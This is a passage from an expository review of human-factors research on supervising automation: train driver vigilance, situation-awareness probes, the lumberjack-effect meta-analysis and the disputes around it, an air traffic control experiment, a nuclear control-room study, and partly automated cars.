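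Before the full results were in, Spring, McIntosh and colleagues (2008) predicted in *Level of automation* that vigilance would be poorest at higher levels of automation. It was poorest with the autopilot, but it did not decline steadily across the lower levels. Compared with the manual group, the group with signals in the cab tended to do better and the group with speed intervention did about as well. In *Counteracting the negative effects of high levels of train automation*, Spring, McIntosh and Baysari (2009) likewise report that students began emergency braking later with the autopilot than in any of the three trains that people drove themselves.

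There was also a trend for responses to get worse over the hour, but only with the autopilot. A short test could miss this. Fatigue also builds up over a session, in professionals as well as students. Brandenburger, Wittkowski and Naumann (2017), in *Countering train driver fatigue in automatic train operation*, tested 26 train drivers in manual and automated modes for two hours and found that fatigue increased significantly. An assessor should run a session as long as a normal shift allows and plant failures both early and late. The early failures are needed to tell whether a slow driver has become slower or was slow from the start.

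### Asking questions while the simulation is frozen

An operator who knows very little about the state of the system may still notice a planted failure because it happened to catch their eye. To find out what operators know, an assessor can stop the simulation and ask them. Marinakos and colleagues did this using Mica Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique. They paused the simulation, blanked the instrument panel and the view from the window, and asked for the train's speed and position, the brake pressure, the bearing temperature and the motor currents. They then compared the answers with the simulator's values.

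Drivers knew the speed most accurately with partial automation, less accurately under manual control, and least accurately with full automation. They knew the bearing temperature most accurately with full automation and least accurately under manual control. Drivers with full automation also gave the most correct answers about the train's position and the motors. So partial automation narrowed drivers' attention to speed, while full automation spread it more widely and left less for speed.

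Several participants said the cruise control was awkward to set because they chose a speed with keys but slowed down with the lever, so they kept looking at the speedometer to check that the train was reaching the chosen speed. With the autopilot, one participant reported having time for "systematically checking all the information" and worrying less about speed.

Drivers' ratings of their own awareness did not match the results of the frozen-screen questions. In the earlier experiment, Lanzilotta and Sheridan asked drivers to rank the modes by how aware they had felt. Nine of 12 ranked manual control highest, and nine ranked full automation lowest. But in the later experiment, drivers' answers to the frozen-screen questions showed that they knew the most under full automation about everything except speed. The drivers who ranked the modes may have meant that they felt less in control, or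 they may have been thinking mainly of speed. Either way, an assessor relying on the ratings could not have discovered that drivers with the autopilot knew more about the bearings.

The questions have four limitations, three of which a careful assessor can reduce.

- People who expect questions may memorise values they would otherwise ignore. Each correct answer earned 1,000 bonus points, worth a dollar, which was also the reward for avoiding a collision. An assessor should not pay people for correct answers if the aim is to see what they normally look at.
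- A question about a reading that hardly changes reveals little. Brake pressure was so steady that almost everyone answered correctly, whether or not they had looked recently.
- Every question in the train experiment was about the present state of the train. None tested the other two levels of situation awareness, understanding and projection.
- Nobody can freeze a real train, so the answers describe how people behave in a simulator.

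There are also statistical reasons for some caution. For both speed and bearing temperature, the researchers tested whether the three modes followed a particular order, and the result for speed was only just statistically significant. Such a test assumes that the researchers chose the order before seeing the data. Few people would have predicted that drivers would know their speed best in the middle mode, and if the researchers chose the order afterwards, the results are less certain than they look. The participants' comments support the results separately from these tests, but they came from the same 12 people.

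### Why attention need not fall steadily as automation rises

The train results make sense if drivers watch the instruments that their remaining job requires. Under manual control, drivers had to watch the speedometer constantly, which left less time for the bearing and motor gauges. The cruise control held the speed, but drivers had the new job of setting it and checking the result. None of the participants in the later experiment said partial automation gave them the least work. The autopilot took over all of these tasks, so drivers had more time for the other gauges and less reason to look at the speedometer.

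This account also explains how an autopilot could produce the best monitoring in one experiment and the worst in another. The motor and bearing failures were unrelated to speed control, so the autopilot freed attention for finding them. A failed signal does concern speed, and Spring and colleagues found that drivers reacted to it latest when the autopilot controlled speed. The lower levels of automation in their experiment added information or a safety net but left the driver in control. Attention may have dropped when drivers switched from driving to supervising, instead of declining a little at every level. With only about ten people in each group, if the groups were equal, the experiment could not rule out a gradual decline as well.

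The reason equipment monitoring suffered with partial automation is less clear. Lanzilotta and Sheridan thought that drivers were looking out of the window to spot where the chosen speed had to change. Marinakos and colleagues thought that drivers were looking at the speedometer. Either habit would take attention away from the motor gauges. Neither team recorded where drivers looked, so both explanations are guesses. Both may be right, since the systems differed. In the earlier experiment, partial automation included a device that stopped the train at stations. The earlier autopilot followed fixed speed limits but ignored signals, so supervising it required more attention to the track.

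The frequency of failures is unlikely to explain the differences between the two experiments, because both had about two failures per trip. Marinakos and colleagues also believed that the earlier experiment had six per trip, but Lanzilotta and Sheridan describe between four and eight in a session of three round trips.

These findings should make a buyer wary of any test that uses only one kind of fault. A buyer would have favoured the autopilot after testing only bearing failures, but manual control after testing only stuck cars. Neither railway experiment tested complacency in the strict sense, because none of the planted faults was in the cruise control or the autopilot. To do that, an assessor would have to make the automation hold the wrong speed and measure how long the driver took to notice.

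### Comparing checks with a schedule

A driver who misses the fault in this test may still have been checking often enough. *Attention and complacency* (Moray and Inagaki, 2000) argues that an operator with several things to watch cannot look at all of them at once, so even one who follows an ideal schedule of checks will miss some faults. Evidence of complacency therefore has to come from comparing the operator's checks with such a schedule.

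For example, suppose a motor fault stays visible for 12 seconds, and a driver's other duties allow at most one check every 20 seconds. If faults start at random moments, a driver who checks that often will catch 12/20, or 60 percent, of them on average. A neglectful driver who checks only every 40 seconds will catch 12/40, or 30 percent. Now suppose an assessor plants ten faults and fails everyone who catches five or fewer. About 37 percent of the drivers who check as often as they can will fail, and about 5 percent of the neglectful drivers will pass.

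To catch every fault, the driver would have to check at least every 12 seconds and give up some other duty. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious a missed motor fault is compared with, say, a missed signal. A schedule therefore has to consider all the operator's duties together. The assessor can start by finding, for each instrument, how long a fault is visible before it is too late to act, and subtracting the time the operator needs to respond. Checking at intervals no longer than the remainder would catch every fault. If one person cannot check all the instruments that often, some misses are due to the demands of the job rather than the operator.

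The objection also applies to the 1993 experiment. The people whose automation had constant reliability missed more failures than those whose automation had variable reliability, but this shows complacency only if they should have been checking as often as the other group.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tries to settle this by calculating the best checking strategy for a simulated flight with several tasks, one of them automated. According to the model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, so reliability would not have justified checking less. When the researchers applied the model to existing data, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the best strategy, but they became more efficient over time. If complacency were the cause, their checking should have got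 worse as they came to rely on the automation.

This weakens the case that complacency caused the 1993 result, but it does not refute the finding that people using automation of constant reliability detected fewer failures. The model's result also depends on the penalties it assigns to looking and to missing a fault. With different penalties, or in a task where each check takes longer, the best strategy might well depend on reliability.

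Even a good schedule shows only whether people looked often enough, not whether they took in what they saw. In the spacecraft experiment, some students opened every necessary reading and still accepted the wrong diagnosis.

### Tracking the eyes

An eye tracker can record when operators check an open instrument panel, which the panel itself does not. In a train cab, it could show whether drivers using cruise control were looking at the speedometer or out of the window. It can also record how the eyes behave between checks, which may reveal something about the operator's state of mind.

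In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) tried to separate two easily confused states. They define disengagement as giving less mental effort to the task, which can come and go from one minute to the next, whereas vigilance declines over a long session. Telling the two apart would be useful because a disengaged operator may need something to do, while one whose vigilance has declined may need a rest.

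Twelve volunteers watched a simplified aircraft display for about 90 minutes. Whenever the autopilot made a clear change to the altitude, speed, heading or flaps, the volunteers judged whether it had followed a simple rule. The changes came 8 to 92 seconds apart, and short gaps were the most common so that waiting longer did not make the next change easier to predict. The researchers used long gaps to produce disengagement and time spent on the task to reduce vigilance. They analysed eye movements in the four seconds before each change, when nothing on the display should have attracted the eye.

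After longer gaps, people responded more slowly. Their eyes also jumped from place to place less often and made fewer but longer pauses. Later in the session, people blinked more often and for longer, and their eye pauses became shorter. Their eyelids also seemed to droop, but this result became uncertain when the analysis allowed for differences between people.

The researchers' estimates imply that people made about 10 percent fewer eye jumps after the longest gap than after the shortest, and blinked roughly 60 percent more often by the end of the session than at the start. So in practice, it would be much easier to see that someone had been working for a long time than that their attention had just drifted.

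The later changes also may not show a loss of vigilance that matters for performance. People were just as accurate late in the session and, if anything, slightly faster, though a break halfway through may have helped. An assessor who treated frequent blinking as proof of poor monitoring would have marked people down even though their performance had not declined. The analysis also left out trials in which people gave no response, and these may include the moments when they were least attentive.

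The researchers then tried to predict from the eye movements whether each response would be fast or slow. Their best result was 56 percent correct, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They made the task easier by leaving out responses of medium speed, and they trained the program separately on each person's data. The result shows that eye movements carry some information about attention, but too little for a supervisor to tell whether a particular operator is paying attention at a given moment. Ficarella and colleagues call for larger studies, including pilots in flight simulators.

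#### When the mind wanders

An eye tracker also cannot show what a person is thinking about. Someone may look at the altimeter while planning dinner. Researchers usually detect mind wandering by interrupting people and asking what they were thinking about. This has the same drawback as freezing the simulation, because people who expect to be asked may monitor their thoughts more closely.

Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2018), in *Out of the loop, in your bubble*, found that the reliability of automation did not affect mind wandering, although mind wandering did influence how engaged people were in the task. People can miss a failure without their minds wandering from the job, so this finding is compatible with the 1993 experiment, in which the pattern of reliability made a large difference to how many failures people caught. The volunteers in 1993 may have been concentrating on steering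 and managing fuel, which would explain why they detected failures so well when they had nothing else to do.

The two experiments used different tasks and varied reliability in different ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. If it holds, making operators more suspicious of the automation may improve how they divide their attention between instruments without stopping them from daydreaming. An assessor can try to distinguish the two problems by planting a failure during normal work and, if the operator misses it, immediately asking what he or she was doing and thinking about. An operator who was busy with another gauge may need a different workload or schedule, while one who was daydreaming may need more to do.

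## Checking the result against the combined evidence

The experiments described so far had conflicting results on whether more automation makes people worse at handling its failures. Manzey and colleagues found a weak loss of manual control at the highest degree of automation, while Lorenz and colleagues found that operators coped better at the highest degree than at the middle one. Both experiments were small, so chance may explain some of the conflict, and combining many studies should reduce its effect.

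Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey statistically combined the results of separate studies in a 2014 meta-analysis in *Human Factors*. It is the main support for the lumberjack effect as a general claim. It provides strong evidence that automation helps while it works, but weaker evidence, almost entirely from student participants, that a higher degree of automation makes failures worse.

### Turning 18 experiments into ranks

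Onnasch and colleagues looked for experiments since 1990 that had compared at least two degrees of automation, and found 18. They ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation, always giving manual control a rank of 0.

A conventional meta-analysis averages effect sizes, but few of the original articles reported them. Onnasch and colleagues therefore ranked the outcomes too. If two conditions differed significantly, the one with the better result got the higher rank; otherwise they tied.

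The next step was to measure how well the two rankings agreed, using Kendall's tau. Suppose an experiment compares aids A, B and C, in rising order of automation, and people using them find 70, 80 and 90 percent of faults. The three pairs to compare are A with B, A with C, and B with C. Tau is the number of pairs in the expected order, minus the number in the reverse order, divided by the total number of pairs. If all the differences are significant, tau is (3 − 0)/3 = +1. If people found 70, 90 and 80 percent instead, tau would be (2 − 1)/3 = +.33.

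Ties need a correction. If A and B do not differ significantly and C is better than both, two pairs are in the expected order and one is tied. The usual correction divides by the square root of the number of pairs times the number of untied pairs, which gives 2/√(3 × 2) = +.82. Values of +.82 or −.82 occur four times in the meta-analysis. When no conditions differed significantly, Onnasch and colleagues entered zero.

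They then averaged tau across the studies, giving each study equal weight. The average shows how consistently an outcome rises or falls with the degree of automation, but not how much it changes. An aid that saves one second and an aid that saves a minute both count as +1 if the difference is significant.

Statistical significance also depends on the number of participants. A real effect in a small experiment will often enter the average as zero, so the method may understate how consistent an effect is, as Onnasch and colleagues acknowledge.

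### The averages

For each of five outcomes, the table gives the average tau and the number of studies in which the outcome rose with the degree of automation, fell as it increased, or showed little or no relation to it.

| Outcome | Studies | Average tau | Rose | Little or no relation | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +.51 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −.34 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
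| Performance on a second task, automation working | 8 | +.29 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Rated workload | 12 | −.24 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

(The text of the article gives the average for the second task as +.03, but the eight individual values average +.29, as the article's own table says.)

All five averages are in the direction the lumberjack effect predicts. If there were no ties, a tau of +.51 would mean that about three in four pairs of conditions were in the expected order, and a tau of −.34 would mean that about two in three were. The benefit is therefore more consistent than the drawback. Onnasch and colleagues concluded that the results "fairly conclusively" confirmed the lumberjack effect, although they were more cautious about situation awareness.

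That conclusion is too strong for the failure half of the tradeoff. Onnasch and colleagues used one-sided tests, which can detect only a difference from zero in the predicted direction. Such a test makes sense when an effect in the other direction is implausible or uninteresting, but Lorenz and colleagues had already reported one. In two-sided tests, the probability of getting an average at least this far from zero by chance would be about 6 percent for return-to-manual performance, 8 percent for the second task and 10 percent for situation awareness. Only the result for routine performance would meet the usual 5 percent threshold.

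The result for workload is weaker still. The article reports a one-sided probability of .056, just short of significance. But the test statistic it reports (t = −1.284, from 12 studies) corresponds to a probability of about .11, so the reported value appears to be half what it should be.

The nine studies of return-to-manual performance also overlap in authorship, since every one has Endsley, Kaber, Parasuraman or Manzey as an author. This is common in a small field, but researchers who reuse a task and its scoring method can repeat the same bias. Two of the studies come from Manzey's group, and they have the most negative values apart from Endsley and Kiris's. Without these two studies, the average weakens from −.34 to −.17 and is no longer close to significance.

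One of those two studies is the life-support experiment, which shows how the ranking can make weak evidence look strong. Manzey and colleagues described their evidence of lost manual control as weak, but the meta-analysis counts it as −.82.

The effect may still be real despite these weaknesses. Five of the nine studies found that return-to-manual performance fell as automation increased, and only one found a clear rise. The method also turned some real losses into zeros. The average makes it reasonable to expect a loss in a laboratory task, but a buyer cannot use it to predict how large the loss will be.

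### Outcomes that the averages leave out

None of the averages measures how often people checked the primary instruments or where they looked. The closest measure is situation awareness, which Onnasch and colleagues defined broadly to include answers to questions asked while a simulation is frozen, questionnaires in which people rate their own awareness, and errors of omission and commission. They reasoned that someone who follows wrong advice has not realised that the automation made a mistake.

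But people can make the same error for different reasons. In the life-support experiment, some students followed the wrong diagnosis without opening the displays that contradicted it, while others followed it even after opening all of them. Both count as a loss of situation awareness, so we can't conclude from the average of −.29 that people with more automation monitor their instruments less.

Return-to-manual performance, on the other hand, covers only cases in which the automation stopped working altogether and people had to do the task themselves. It excludes trials in which the automation kept running but gave wrong advice.

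The meta-analysis excludes some of the most worrying evidence. In the icing trial by Sarter and Schroeder, pilots whose aid gave them inaccurate information stalled far more often than pilots without an aid. The meta-analysis takes only one value from that trial, a +1 for routine performance, so the trial counts as the strongest possible evidence for automation's benefit and adds no evidence of its drawback. A buyer worried about wrong advice will learn more from the trial than from the meta-analysis's average.

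Because the ranking includes manual control, the averages also mix the effect of having automation with the effect of having more of it. Suppose that people with any aid do worse after a failure than people who never had one, but that the degree of automation makes no difference. With manual control and three aids, tau would be −.71, which looks like strong evidence that the degree matters. The life-support experiment has a tau of this size for situation awareness. In that experiment, students with an aid misdiagnosed the critical fault more often than students without one, but the three aided groups did not differ reliably.

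### A boundary between analysis and action

Onnasch and colleagues also looked for conditions that made the tradeoff stronger or weaker. They saw no effect from the number of tasks people had to do, the use of experts or the type of display, though with 18 studies they could easily have missed one. They did find a pattern when they separated automation that gathers and analyses information from automation that chooses or carries out actions.

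In the six studies that included conditions on both sides of that line, the average tau was +.68 for routine performance and −.90 for return-to-manual performance. Onnasch and colleagues suggested that choosing actions themselves helps people stay aware of the situation, which helps them when the automation breaks down. On this account, people become much more vulnerable to a breakdown when the automation starts choosing actions for them.

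The figure of −.90 looks like the strongest result in the meta-analysis, but only two of the six studies measured return-to-manual performance. They are the life-support experiment (−.82) and another by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (−1). Both come from the same group, and two of the authors of the meta-analysis worked on both. The other four studies contribute only to the average for routine performance. (That average also seems to be wrong, since the six values in the table give +.74, but the difference does not affect the argument.)

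In the life-support experiment, the loss also occurred beyond the proposed boundary, which lies between an aid that only gives a diagnosis and one that also advises what to do. The groups using these two aids both improved at manual control. Only the group whose aid carried out the actions failed to improve. If this experiment shows a boundary at all, it is between choosing an action and carrying it out.

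There are still reasons to take the proposal seriously. Sarter and Schroeder found that wrong information did more harm when the display recommended an action, and Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman had a similar result with military decisions. Those experiments concern wrong advice, however, and the boundary analysis did not count it. The boundary is best treated as a hypothesis that the researchers formed after seeing the data, and that someone now needs to test on new data. (Designers have already drawn advice from it.)

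### Whether intermediate automation is best

If automation helps while it works and causes trouble when it fails, an intermediate amount might give most of the benefit with little of the trouble. Endsley and Kiris proposed this in 1995, after an experiment in which people made decisions with different amounts of computer help and then lost that help. They concluded that intermediate levels were best for preserving situation awareness and how well people performed once they had to work manually.

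Endsley and Kaber explored the idea further in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). They divided a simulated control task into four functions (monitoring displays, generating options, selecting an option and implementing it) and assigned each to the person, the computer or both. Thirty people worked at various levels of automation, and the automation failed several times.

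While the system worked, people benefited most from having the computer implement actions, but they recovered less well after a failure if they had not been implementing the actions themselves. When the computer selected the option, workload was lower and situation awareness higher, although performance improved only slightly. Performance was significantly worse when the person and computer generated options together than when either did so alone.

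These results make it hard to recommend intermediate automation in general. A system that selects options and one that helps to generate them can both count as intermediate, yet have opposite effects on performance. The experiment also conflicts with the proposed boundary, because automating the choice of action improved awareness. Recovery suffered when carrying out the action was automated, as in the life-support experiment.

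(The meta-analysis gives this experiment a tau of +.80 for workload, meaning that people reported more work as automation increased. That is difficult to reconcile with the lower workload that Endsley and Kaber reported when the computer selected the options. Other functions may have had the opposite effect, or someone may have reversed a sign.)

Onnasch and colleagues argued that every increase in automation seems to add to the risk of poor performance when operators return to manual control. They therefore rejected the simple rule that intermediate automation is best.

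However, tau cannot establish this. The meta-analysis can show that performance tends to fall somewhere along the scale, but not where. Suppose people perform equally well after losing aid A or aid B, and worse after losing aid C. Tau is −.82. It is also −.82 if they perform well after losing A and equally badly after losing B or C. In the first case, B would be an excellent compromise, since losing it harms performance no more than losing A. In the second, losing B harms performance as much as losing C.

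The meta-analysis therefore neither supports nor refutes the claim for intermediate automation. Anyone considering an intermediate system would have to test it against the next lower and next higher degrees of automation, measuring performance both in routine operation and after a failure.

### A larger experiment in air traffic control

Most of the studies in the meta-analysis were too small to measure the drawback precisely. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) used a much larger group in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*. They trained 204 students to direct simulated air traffic, accepting aircraft into a sector, handing them off and keeping them apart.

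Half the students had an aid that highlighted every pair of aircraft flying at the same altitude on converging paths. Only some of these pairs would come too close, so the student still had to judge each one and intervene if necessary. The other half had an aid that detected conflicts and resolved them by sending one aircraft 1,000 feet higher. There were 30 conflicts in three half-hour sessions. In both groups, the automation handled 24 correctly and missed the same six.

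Students with the more automated aid took an average of 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts that the aid missed, a statistically significant difference of 0.46 standard deviations. If the times are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen student with the more automated aid would be slower than one with the other aid about 63 percent of the time. The groups did not differ reliably in how many of the missed conflicts they resolved.

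This is good evidence that the degree of automation can matter, because both groups had an aid and there was no manual group to exaggerate the difference. It also shows why small experiments disagree. With 15 students in each group, an experiment would have had only about a one-in-four chance of finding a significant effect if the true effect were this size. The meta-analysis would have recorded a nonsignificant result as zero and a significant one as −1, the value for a perfect relation, even though the two groups overlap considerably.

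The slower responses do not necessarily mean that students with the more automated aid had stopped watching. Students with the highlighting aid also raised significantly more false alarms, intervening when aircraft would have passed safely. Their aid highlighted these near misses as well as real conflicts, which may have made them quicker to intervene. Some of the 12-second difference may therefore reflect greater willingness to act rather than closer attention. Griffiths and colleagues did not measure situation awareness, which might have helped separate these two explanations.

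Returning to manual control also involved something different in this experiment than in the life-support experiment. The automation missed one conflict but kept handling the others, and the student had to notice the omission. This is closer to many real failures than a complete breakdown is, but it tests how people detect a failure and how they recover from it at the same time. An aid that misses one conflict in five also gives people more reason to keep checking than most automation in real use would.

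#### Workload and trust before a failure

Griffiths and colleagues paused the task every three minutes and asked the students to rate their workload, fatigue, engagement and trust in the automation from 1 to 10. They wanted to see whether these ratings could predict a poor response to the next failure.

For each point that a student's workload rose above their own average, the odds of resolving a missed conflict fell by a factor of 1.75. For fatigue, the factor was 1.40. These relationships did not differ reliably between the two aids.

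In this experiment, people did worse when they felt busier than usual. This complicates the common explanation of the tradeoff, that automation leaves people with too little to do and their attention drifts. Any reduction in workload from automation should help people catch its failures, so the extra 12 seconds must have some other cause. The evidence that the more automated aid reduced workload was also weak, as the difference between the groups was not statistically significant (p = .08).

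When a student's trust rose one point above his or her average, the odds of resolving a missed conflict were 1.36 times as high. This result is also surprising, because one would expect trusting people to check less. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that trust may have risen as students learned to predict what the automation would do, including where it would fail.

An earlier experiment by the same group, which also used the more automated aid, found almost the reverse in 102 students. Increases in trust led to slower responses, and workload made no difference. Neither result held up in the new experiment. Employers should not yet use ratings of trust or workload to decide when an operator needs a less automated system.

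### Whether the effect holds for experts

All the students in the air traffic experiment were new to the job. Professional operators know the process far better, work in teams and have years of practice with their equipment. Greg Jamieson, who studies human factors engineering, and Gyrd Skraaning, who runs experiments in nuclear plant simulators, have argued that the lumberjack effect may not apply to professionals.

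The dispute began with a position paper by David Kaber, Endsley's co-author on the 1999 experiment. According to his critics, Kaber accepted that studies of levels of automation gave inconsistent results, but thought the levels were useful to designers and wanted researchers to refine them. Jamieson and Skraaning replied in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, suggesting that the concept itself might be flawed and that adding detail would not fix it.

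They pointed out that only four of the 18 studies in the meta-analysis had used anyone other than students. One of the four tested military personnel on a task outside their expertise, and another used military personnel whose experience only partly matched an imagined future job. The other two were a study of air traffic controllers and the icing trial, which tested airline pilots. Of the four, only the study of controllers provided a value for return-to-manual performance, and that value was zero.

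Endsley has since argued that the study of controllers supports the effect. Its 20 participants did better with the aid in normal conditions. When the aid was unreliable, they tended to do worse with it than by hand, but this difference was not significant (p = .14). Both sides are therefore drawing conclusions about experts from very little data, and this one result cannot establish whether experts are vulnerable.

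Jamieson and Skraaning also questioned whether complex systems can be ranked by their level of automation. They cited a report for the US aviation regulator on several airlines that had based policies on a simple ranking of automation levels. The airlines found that pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions on and off in combinations that do not fit such a ranking, and dropped the rigid definitions. The degree of automation avoids some of this difficulty by ranking only systems that are comparable at every stage. But the more functions a cockpit or control room has, the fewer pairs of systems can be ranked this way.

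#### The nuclear plant experiment

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the effect on experts in a simulator of a complete nuclear control room. Eight crews of three licensed operators followed plant procedures with a computerised system. Each crew worked under four conditions, one manual and three with increasing degrees of automation.

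In each condition, the crew first spent about half an hour testing the plant's pressure relief valves. One stuck open. The procedure system could not continue because the conditions for its next step were not met, and the operators were expected to close another valve to block the leak. A further fault then brought the relief system back into use, and later the reactor shut down automatically. After both events, the stuck valve caused trouble again and the crew had to block it quickly.

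The degree of automation had no significant effect on workload or on how well the crews dealt with the failure. Situation awareness increased with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* therefore advises designers to be cautious about applying predictions from simple tasks to complex work.

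#### What counts as a failure of the automation

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment had not tested the lumberjack effect. A valve failed, but the procedure system, whose degree of automation (DOA) the experimenters had varied, worked as designed. A system that helps people manage faults, and does not fail itself, might well help them more when it is more automated. Wickens and colleagues argued that a test of the lumberjack effect should have made the procedure system stop working or suggest a wrong step.

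Skraaning and Jamieson responded in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) that this definition is too narrow. They described aviation accidents in which the automation did what its designers intended but received false data from another part of the aircraft. The crews still had to cope with automation that no longer helped them. Endsley, who defends the lumberjack effect, agreed on this point.

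The plant experiment therefore represents a common kind of failure, in which the procedure system could not continue and people had to find a solution themselves. But it provides no evidence about how experts react to wrong advice from an aid they have learned to rely on.

Wickens and colleagues noted that the experiment also had no measure of routine performance, which is half of the tradeoff, so it could not show whether the crews gained anything from the automation. If they gained nothing, perhaps because they hardly used it, they would probably not lose much when it stopped.

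#### Measuring what the crews knew

The sharpest disagreement is over the finding that awareness improved. After each scenario, operators rated how important process parameters had been to how it developed, and the researchers scored how often the operators agreed with plant experts. Wickens and colleagues objected that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Endsley added that the crews gave their ratings after the scenario had ended, so the ratings could not show what the crews had known when the fault occurred.

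Jamieson and Skraaning replied that no measure of situation awareness has been properly validated for this kind of plant, and that freezing the simulation would have disrupted the work. They also found it inconsistent that the meta-analysts accepted operators' errors as a measure of awareness but rejected Jamieson and Skraaning's own measure.

The objection is correct that the ratings cannot show that operators with more automation kept better track of current values. Wickens and colleagues also suggested that the ratings might partly reflect general knowledge of the plant, but this cannot easily explain the result, because the same crews worked in all four conditions and their general knowledge would not have changed with the degree of automation. More probably, the automation gave them more time to understand how the event was developing.

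But the operators themselves reported poorer cooperation with the system and felt more out of touch as automation increased. Wickens and colleagues thought Jamieson and Skraaning had given these reports too little weight. Shayne Loft, one of the researchers on the 2025 air traffic experiment, agreed and argued that experts often know when a system would leave them unable to cope.

Jamieson and Skraaning answered that the operators might simply have disliked an unfamiliar system. The train experiments give some support to their caution, since drivers' ratings of their own awareness did not match what they knew. Still, a plant owner would be unwise to ignore such complaints from licensed operators.

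#### Eight crews and a fault they had seen before

Eight crews are too few to show that an effect is absent. If eight crews each work under two conditions, the experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference exceeds one standard deviation of the crews' individual differences. The effect in the air traffic experiment was less than half a standard deviation, though the two standard deviations are not directly comparable.

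Jamieson and Skraaning accepted that their first analysis might have lacked statistical power. In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), their reply to Wickens and colleagues, they added data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments and kept their sceptical conclusion. They calculated that the larger analysis had a 94 percent chance of detecting an effect, and it again found none on response time (p = .78) or task performance (p = .70). This is a substantial answer, but the 94 percent figure depends on the assumed size of the effect. A large effect is now unlikely, though a small one is still possible.

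A more serious weakness is that every crew faced the same fault, a stuck relief valve, in all four conditions. Endsley argued that crews would hardly have been surprised after the first one. Jamieson and Skraaning had randomized the order of the conditions, and they pointed out that crews still differed in whether and how quickly they found the solution.

Randomising the order prevents one condition from always benefiting from practice, but it cannot make the fourth stuck valve as unexpected as the first. With eight crews and four conditions, in each condition about two crews were meeting the fault for the first time. Loft points out that most studies of automation share this weakness because they present several failures in a single session.

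#### A general law or a tendency

Endsley also objected that a few experiments without the lumberjack effect do not refute it, because she regards the effect as a matter of probability. She argued that competing tasks and unclear displays make it more likely, and the crews in the plant experiment may have had neither. In her view, automation can improve awareness when people have attention to spare, but not when other tasks compete for that attention.

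Jamieson and Skraaning rejected her description of the work. They said the operators did have competing tasks, because they had to diagnose several problems at once while watching for new ones. They also argued that the lumberjack model makes a universal prediction about the degree of automation, so its supporters should either demonstrate the effect in realistic settings or revise the model to include the other conditions on which it depends.

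The two sides disagree less on this point than their language suggests. If displays and competing tasks can remove the effect, the degree of automation alone does not predict how people will handle a failure. Lecture slides published by NASA still make the general claim that a higher degree of automation brings greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it fails. But they add that transparency (showing operators what the automation is doing and why) can reduce those problems.

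Endsley's other evidence is her review of a list of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation. She classified 58 percent of them as cases in which the crew had lost awareness of the situation. These cases show that experts can lose awareness too, but they cannot show that the risk rises with the degree of automation, because the list omits flights on which crews using the same systems noticed a problem and dealt with it.

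A decisive experiment would have to test how professional crews using different degrees of automation respond the first time the automation itself fails. If the effect is as large in experts as it was in the students in the air traffic experiment, an experiment would need about 75 crews for each degree of automation to have an 80% chance of detecting it, with one first failure per crew. Comparing two degrees would take 150 crews, or 450 licensed operators if each crew has three. No one has run an experiment near that scale, and a single plant could not supply enough operators.

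## Partly automated cars and AI agents

Automation that needs human supervision has spread beyond cockpits and control rooms. Many ordinary drivers now have cars that steer themselves, and AI systems do part of the work of doctors and programmers. Someone deciding how much to automate needs to know what improved, how monitoring changed, and what happened when the automation was wrong or absent. Most studies address only one or two of these questions.

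### Cars that steer themselves

A partly automated car controls its steering and speed together, but the driver must keep watching the road and be ready to take over at any moment. The Society of Automotive Engineers calls this level 2 on a scale from 0 (manual) to 5 (fully automated). The driver's most important primary instrument is the road, which shows where the car is heading whatever the dashboard displays.

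Automatic steering seems to free much more attention than automatic speed control, as de Winter, Happee and colleagues found in *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload* (2014). On a scale from 0 to 100, drivers rated their workload at an average of 43.5 under manual control and 38.6 with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance from the car ahead while the driver steers. They rated it at 22.7 on average with systems that also steered. Drivers with a task on a screen in the car completed 12 percent more of it with adaptive cruise control than under manual control, but 2.6 times as much when the car also steered. A likely reason is that someone steering by hand has to look at the road and make a correction at least every three seconds.

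Drivers could use the extra attention to become more aware of the situation than manual drivers if they had instructions or a motive to look for objects around them, but they were less aware if they were busy with something else. De Winter and colleagues included systems that let the driver stop watching the road for a while, so their figures may not hold for a car that needs constant supervision.

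*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) covers only level 2 automation. It combines 41 studies, 19 on real roads or tracks and 22 in simulators, with 1,482 participants in total. Effect sizes are in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In the table, a negative value means more workload, more looking away or more unrelated activity with automation than under manual control.

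| Outcome | Samples | Effect size | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | 26 | 0.04 | −0.08 to 0.15 |
| Gaze | 17 | −0.51 | −0.73 to −0.29 |
| Other activities, all studies | 10 | −0.28 | −0.51 to −0.05 |
| Other activities, simulators | 3 | −0.76 | −1.03 to −0.48 |
| Other activities, real roads | 7 | −0.11 | −0.29 to 0.07 |

Drivers looked away more with automation even though their workload was about the same. This fits poorly with the idea that attention drifts because the job has become easier. Supervising the car may replace the work of driving with another kind of work. When drivers had a second task in both modes, they reported less workload with automation (an effect of 0.58), so the reduction may be noticeable only when they have something else to do.

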